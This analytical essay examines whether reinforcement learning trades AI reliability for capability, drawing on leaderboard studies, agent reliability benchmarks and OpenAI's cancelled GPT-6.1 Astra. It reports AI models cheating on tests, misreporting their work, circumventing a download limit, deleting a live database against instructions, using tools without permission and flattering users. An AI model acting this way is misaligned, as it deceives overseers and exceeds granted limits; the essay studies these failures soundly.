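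### Training near the limit of a model's ability

The August 2026 essay that urges developers to use less reinforcement learning is mainly about the fourth premise. Its author argues that training on tasks a model can barely do wears down its honesty and restraint, because anything that doesn't help earn the reward gets in the way. Easier tasks leave some room for these traits. The author compares this to how a child who finds school easy has time to daydream, while a struggling classmate thinks only about grades.

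The essay also describes a possible mechanism suggested by another writer. Anthropic's researchers found an internal pattern in a model that works somewhat like desperation. It becomes active when tests fail repeatedly and makes cheating more likely. If developers mostly train on tasks the model usually fails, this pattern may be active during much of training, including the few successful attempts that training reinforces.

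As a remedy, the author proposes using tasks that the model passes about once in four tries and giving up the last few percent of improvement. The author also suggests using a large model with little reinforcement learning for conversation, and smaller models with a lot of it for programming.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed described using tasks with pass rates from about 2% to 70%, so a 25% pass rate isn't unusual, and the proposal would change the mix of tasks rather than introduce a new kind. Easier tasks also give more frequent feedback. In 64 attempts, a model with a 25% pass rate succeeds about 16 times. With a 1.5% pass rate it succeeds about once, and on 38% of such tasks it never succeeds, so the model learns nothing from them. But a success on an easy task probably teaches the model less.

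One commenter asked whether anyone had compared training on tasks with pass rates of 25% and 1.5%, and gave a hypothetical example of why it matters. If each hard task improved the model ten times as much as an easy one but did a hundred times as much damage to its behaviour, a developer could get the same improvement from ten times as many easy tasks, with a tenth of the damage. If each hard task did only ten times as much damage, switching to easy tasks would not reduce the damage.

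The essay reports no such experiment, and nobody appears to have published one. It would need careful design, because a grader's mistakes matter more on hard tasks. Suppose a grader passes one in a hundred faulty attempts and the agent always claims success. About 3% of the passes will be faulty work if 25% of attempts are sound, but about 40% will be if only 1.5% are sound. A model trained on the hard tasks might therefore learn to cheat because many of its rewards came from cheating or unnoticed mistakes, even if strain had no effect. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the comparison with tasks whose results a program can check almost perfectly. If the model still became less honest on hard tasks, the essay's explanation would look much stronger.

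Another commenter doubted that anyone would accept the remedy. This person had asked Claude Fable how an obscure part of a video game worked. The model found that nobody had written about it, so it located the game's code, got around a download limit, read the decompiled source and explained the answer. Customers will pay for that kind of persistence, but an agent that gets around limits is dangerous when a limit is there for a reason.

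### What leaderboards reward

Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for one, gives the best public view of what developers compete for. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which drew on about two million of these comparisons, describes a close race. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model regained the lead for Google a day later.

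The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

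The first pair differed only by luck. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 10. On that assumption, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably weren't identical, so choosing the best one could have raised the score by more. The paper's simulations of this effect give inconsistent figures (a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another), so the real submissions are better evidence.

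The site also didn't guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one people could use. Singh and colleagues note that Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one it released. This is good evidence that Meta wanted a high rank, but it doesn't fit the trade-off argument very well. The ranking misrepresented the public model's quality, but that didn't necessarily make the model less reliable.

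Developers can also train on the site's data. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of Chatbot Arena data and compared its answers with those of a Llama model of similar size. The test prompts came from the same site, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on a broad knowledge test |
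|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly, so a model can gain a lot on the leaderboard without knowing any more. But this was supervised fine-tuning, and the team didn't measure honesty or calibration, so the result doesn't show that optimizing for votes makes a model less reliable. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than rivals' models.

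The votes aren't very trustworthy. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that a model can move by up to five places in the rankings if 10% of the votes come from people who don't care or who want to promote it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when Chatbot Arena's voters were wrong about morals or relationships, they favoured answers that agreed with them. A developer training for these votes therefore has some reason to make its chatbot agree too readily.

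This evidence supports the premise that developers competed for visible gains, at least up to 2025. But a high rank isn't the same as commercial success, and none of these studies measures how many customers a developer gains by rising a few places. Leaderboards can also reward reliability. Artificial Analysis, for example, publishes how often each model guesses, so a developer can advertise a low rate.

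### Reliability across two years of models

If more reinforcement learning generally makes models less reliable, newer models should do worse on tests of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer service for an airline and may have to change bookings or issue refunds.

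The agents attempted each task five times. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, the outcome consistency for that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The overall consistency score also includes how similar the agent's steps and costs were across attempts.

To measure predictability, the team asked each agent after a task how confident it was that it had succeeded. The score is one minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The team defined safety narrowly, combining how often an agent broke a rule, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity, with how serious the violations were.

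The table compares an early model with two later ones. Its figures come from Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the university's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. For the two older models, the table uses the GAIA rows that are consistent with their averages across both tests.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Safety |
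|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Accuracy and predictability both rose greatly. Safety improved on τ-bench, where Claude 3 Haiku had broken at least one rule in 64% of tasks. Consistency rose only slightly on τ-bench. On GAIA, the early model had the highest consistency score of the three, largely because it failed nearly every time. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on GAIA was 0.60, which means at most 58% of the tasks had the same outcome all five times.

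The gain in predictability is less useful than it looks. Newer models' stated confidence matches their overall success rate much more closely, but it isn't much better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. An agent with accuracy *a* that always stated a confidence of *a* would score 1 − *a*(1 − *a*) on predictability. For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench this comes to 0.84, the same as its actual score. Claude 3 Haiku could also have scored 0.84 this way but got 0.38, mostly because it was badly overconfident. On GAIA, the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure was 73% for Claude 3 Haiku, 80% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5.

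The table probably overstates the progress from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, because it uses GPT-5.2 without the medium reasoning setting, which the team tested separately. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

Calibration and safety improved and consistency mostly stayed the same, which doesn't fit the claim that developers gave up reliability to gain accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also found that reasoning models, which usually get more reinforcement learning, were generally more reliable than others, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy. They suspect that calibration and safety improved because developers deliberately trained for them, but can't confirm this. Developers don't disclose how much reinforcement learning each model received, so the comparison can't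 separate its effect from that of better pretraining or larger models.

The tests also don't measure whether an agent reports its own work truthfully, which was the main problem in Greenblatt's account. An agent that cheated the same way every time would look consistent. The Princeton team did find many cases in which an agent went straight to a website that hosted GAIA's answers, and it blocked the common sites before producing its final results.

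### Reasons to make reliable models

The opposing argument starts from the fact that unreliable products annoy paying customers. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Failures can also be expensive. In one incident they mention, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to.

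How much a customer will pay for reliability depends on whether someone checks the work. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers usually review the code before using it. A company that lets an agent issue refunds without review has no such protection. If customers hand over more whole jobs to agents, competition should increasingly favour reliable agents.

Customers can only reward what they notice, though. They can see in an afternoon that a new model finishes harder tasks, but they may take months to discover that it leaves problems out of its reports. Customers who tell a survey that unreliability concerns them may still choose the more capable product. Nobody has published an estimate of how many sales a developer loses when a model misreports its work.

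Developers can also use reinforcement learning to make models more reliable. Penalties for wrong answers have taught models to abstain, and Gemini 4 Argon's 4% guessing rate on AA-Omniscience shows that a leading commercial model need not guess often. These examples are strong evidence against the idea that the method itself makes models unreliable. However, they mostly involve questions with known answers, and it is much harder to reward a model for giving an honest account of a week's programming.

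### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes give up a release because a model isn't reliable enough. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which is based on a Wall Street Journal article. In that article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) writes that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

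Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was also worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

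This is the closest public match to the pattern that critics describe, because OpenAI's new model was more capable than the one before but less truthful about its work. OpenAI hasn't said what caused the decline in truthfulness. Possible causes include more reinforcement learning, a badly built set of tasks, or a change in safety training.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the premise that developers accept a loss of reliability. The company had found a flaw that many users wouldn't have noticed at first, and it gave up a model that would probably have attracted customers. The sacrifice was limited, though, because OpenAI had other new products to sell in the meantime. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before.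 GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November.

Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. OpenAI had earlier released GPT-5.6 even though it admitted in the system card that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. It had also released a GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts, but said afterwards that it had misjudged the evidence, which is different from knowingly accepting a loss of reliability. OpenAI has therefore both released and withheld models with known honesty problems, so the last premise is sometimes true but not always.

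### Christiano's defence of RLHF

People were arguing about the commercial side of RLHF before agent training became common. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends the early work, including the 2017 experiments with simulated robots and video games, against the charge that it mainly hastened the arrival of dangerous systems by making AI more useful and profitable.

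Christiano never expected simple RLHF to be enough, because people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI does. But researchers had to build the basic method before they could study how it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also depend on learning from expensive human judgements. In Christiano's experience, most machine learning researchers before 2017 thought such training was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems.

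Christiano replied to the commercial charge that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He also argued that other people would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. If researchers had held it back, he thought, the public would have underestimated AI for longer, and investment would then have surged more suddenly. In a footnote added much later, he made a "wild" guess that the work on RLHF, together with early language model training at OpenAI, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

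A commenter called Oliver found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. Oliver argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's effect was like an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He thought people were impressed mostly because ChatGPT was easy to use and they hadn't realised how good language models had become. He believed a version trained only on good example conversations would have had much the same effect.

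OpenAI's InstructGPT results partly support each view. Labellers clearly preferred the RLHF model to the supervised one, which matters for a product that people choose by trying it, but they judged the two almost equally suitable as a customer assistant. One commenter suggested that RLHF may do more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones. It would then matter to a company worried about its reputation, even if average quality barely changed.

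The commenters also discussed Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. They believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Oliver saw it as evidence that a chatbot needs RLHF to be commercially viable, while another commenter thought that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. If Microsoft did train Sydney without RLHF, its behavior is a reason not to assume that a model with less reinforcement learning will be more reliable.

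Christiano argues persuasively that RLHF was worth studying and that somebody would have developed it anyway. He was writing about human feedback and the speed of AI progress, so his defence has less bearing on the current worry, which is mostly about automatic rewards for agents and whether the resulting models tell the truth. His defence does weaken the suggestion that reliability and commercial value must conflict, since following instructions and avoiding abusive replies made the product better and safer to use.

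### A trade-off, a poor reward or a release decision

Three different situations can look like the same trade-off from outside.

Rewarding a model for reliability doesn't have to make it worse at something users want. He and colleagues' model learned to abstain and kept its underlying ability. There can be a trade-off when training discourages guessing, though, since the penalties in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also eliminated many correct answers.

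If a poorly chosen reward makes a model less reliable, the developer can change the reward and keep training. Most of the controlled evidence fits this explanation, including the experiments in which changing the score for wrong answers turned a model that always guessed into one that often abstained. The uneven progress in Princeton's tests also fits, if developers trained for calibration and safety but not for consistency. If the reward is at fault, using less reinforcement learning would reduce the damage, but it would also lose improvements that a better reward could keep.

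After training, a developer whose model has a known weakness must choose whether to sell it, delay it or spend more time fixing it. Competition probably matters most, since a rival's launch can hurt a developer that delays. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra show that this decision can go either way. Better graders wouldn't settle it, but publishing the test results before each release would let customers take the weakness into account.

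A poor reward is hardest to tell apart from an unavoidable trade-off when nobody can check the work well. If an expert needs several days to find the hidden faults in a large software project, a developer can't easily replace a grader that misses them. A better reward may exist in principle but cost too much to use on thousands of attempts. For such work, the essay's advice to train less, or on easier tasks, might be the cheapest protection available, and the missing comparison between pass rates of 25% and 1.5% would be especially useful.
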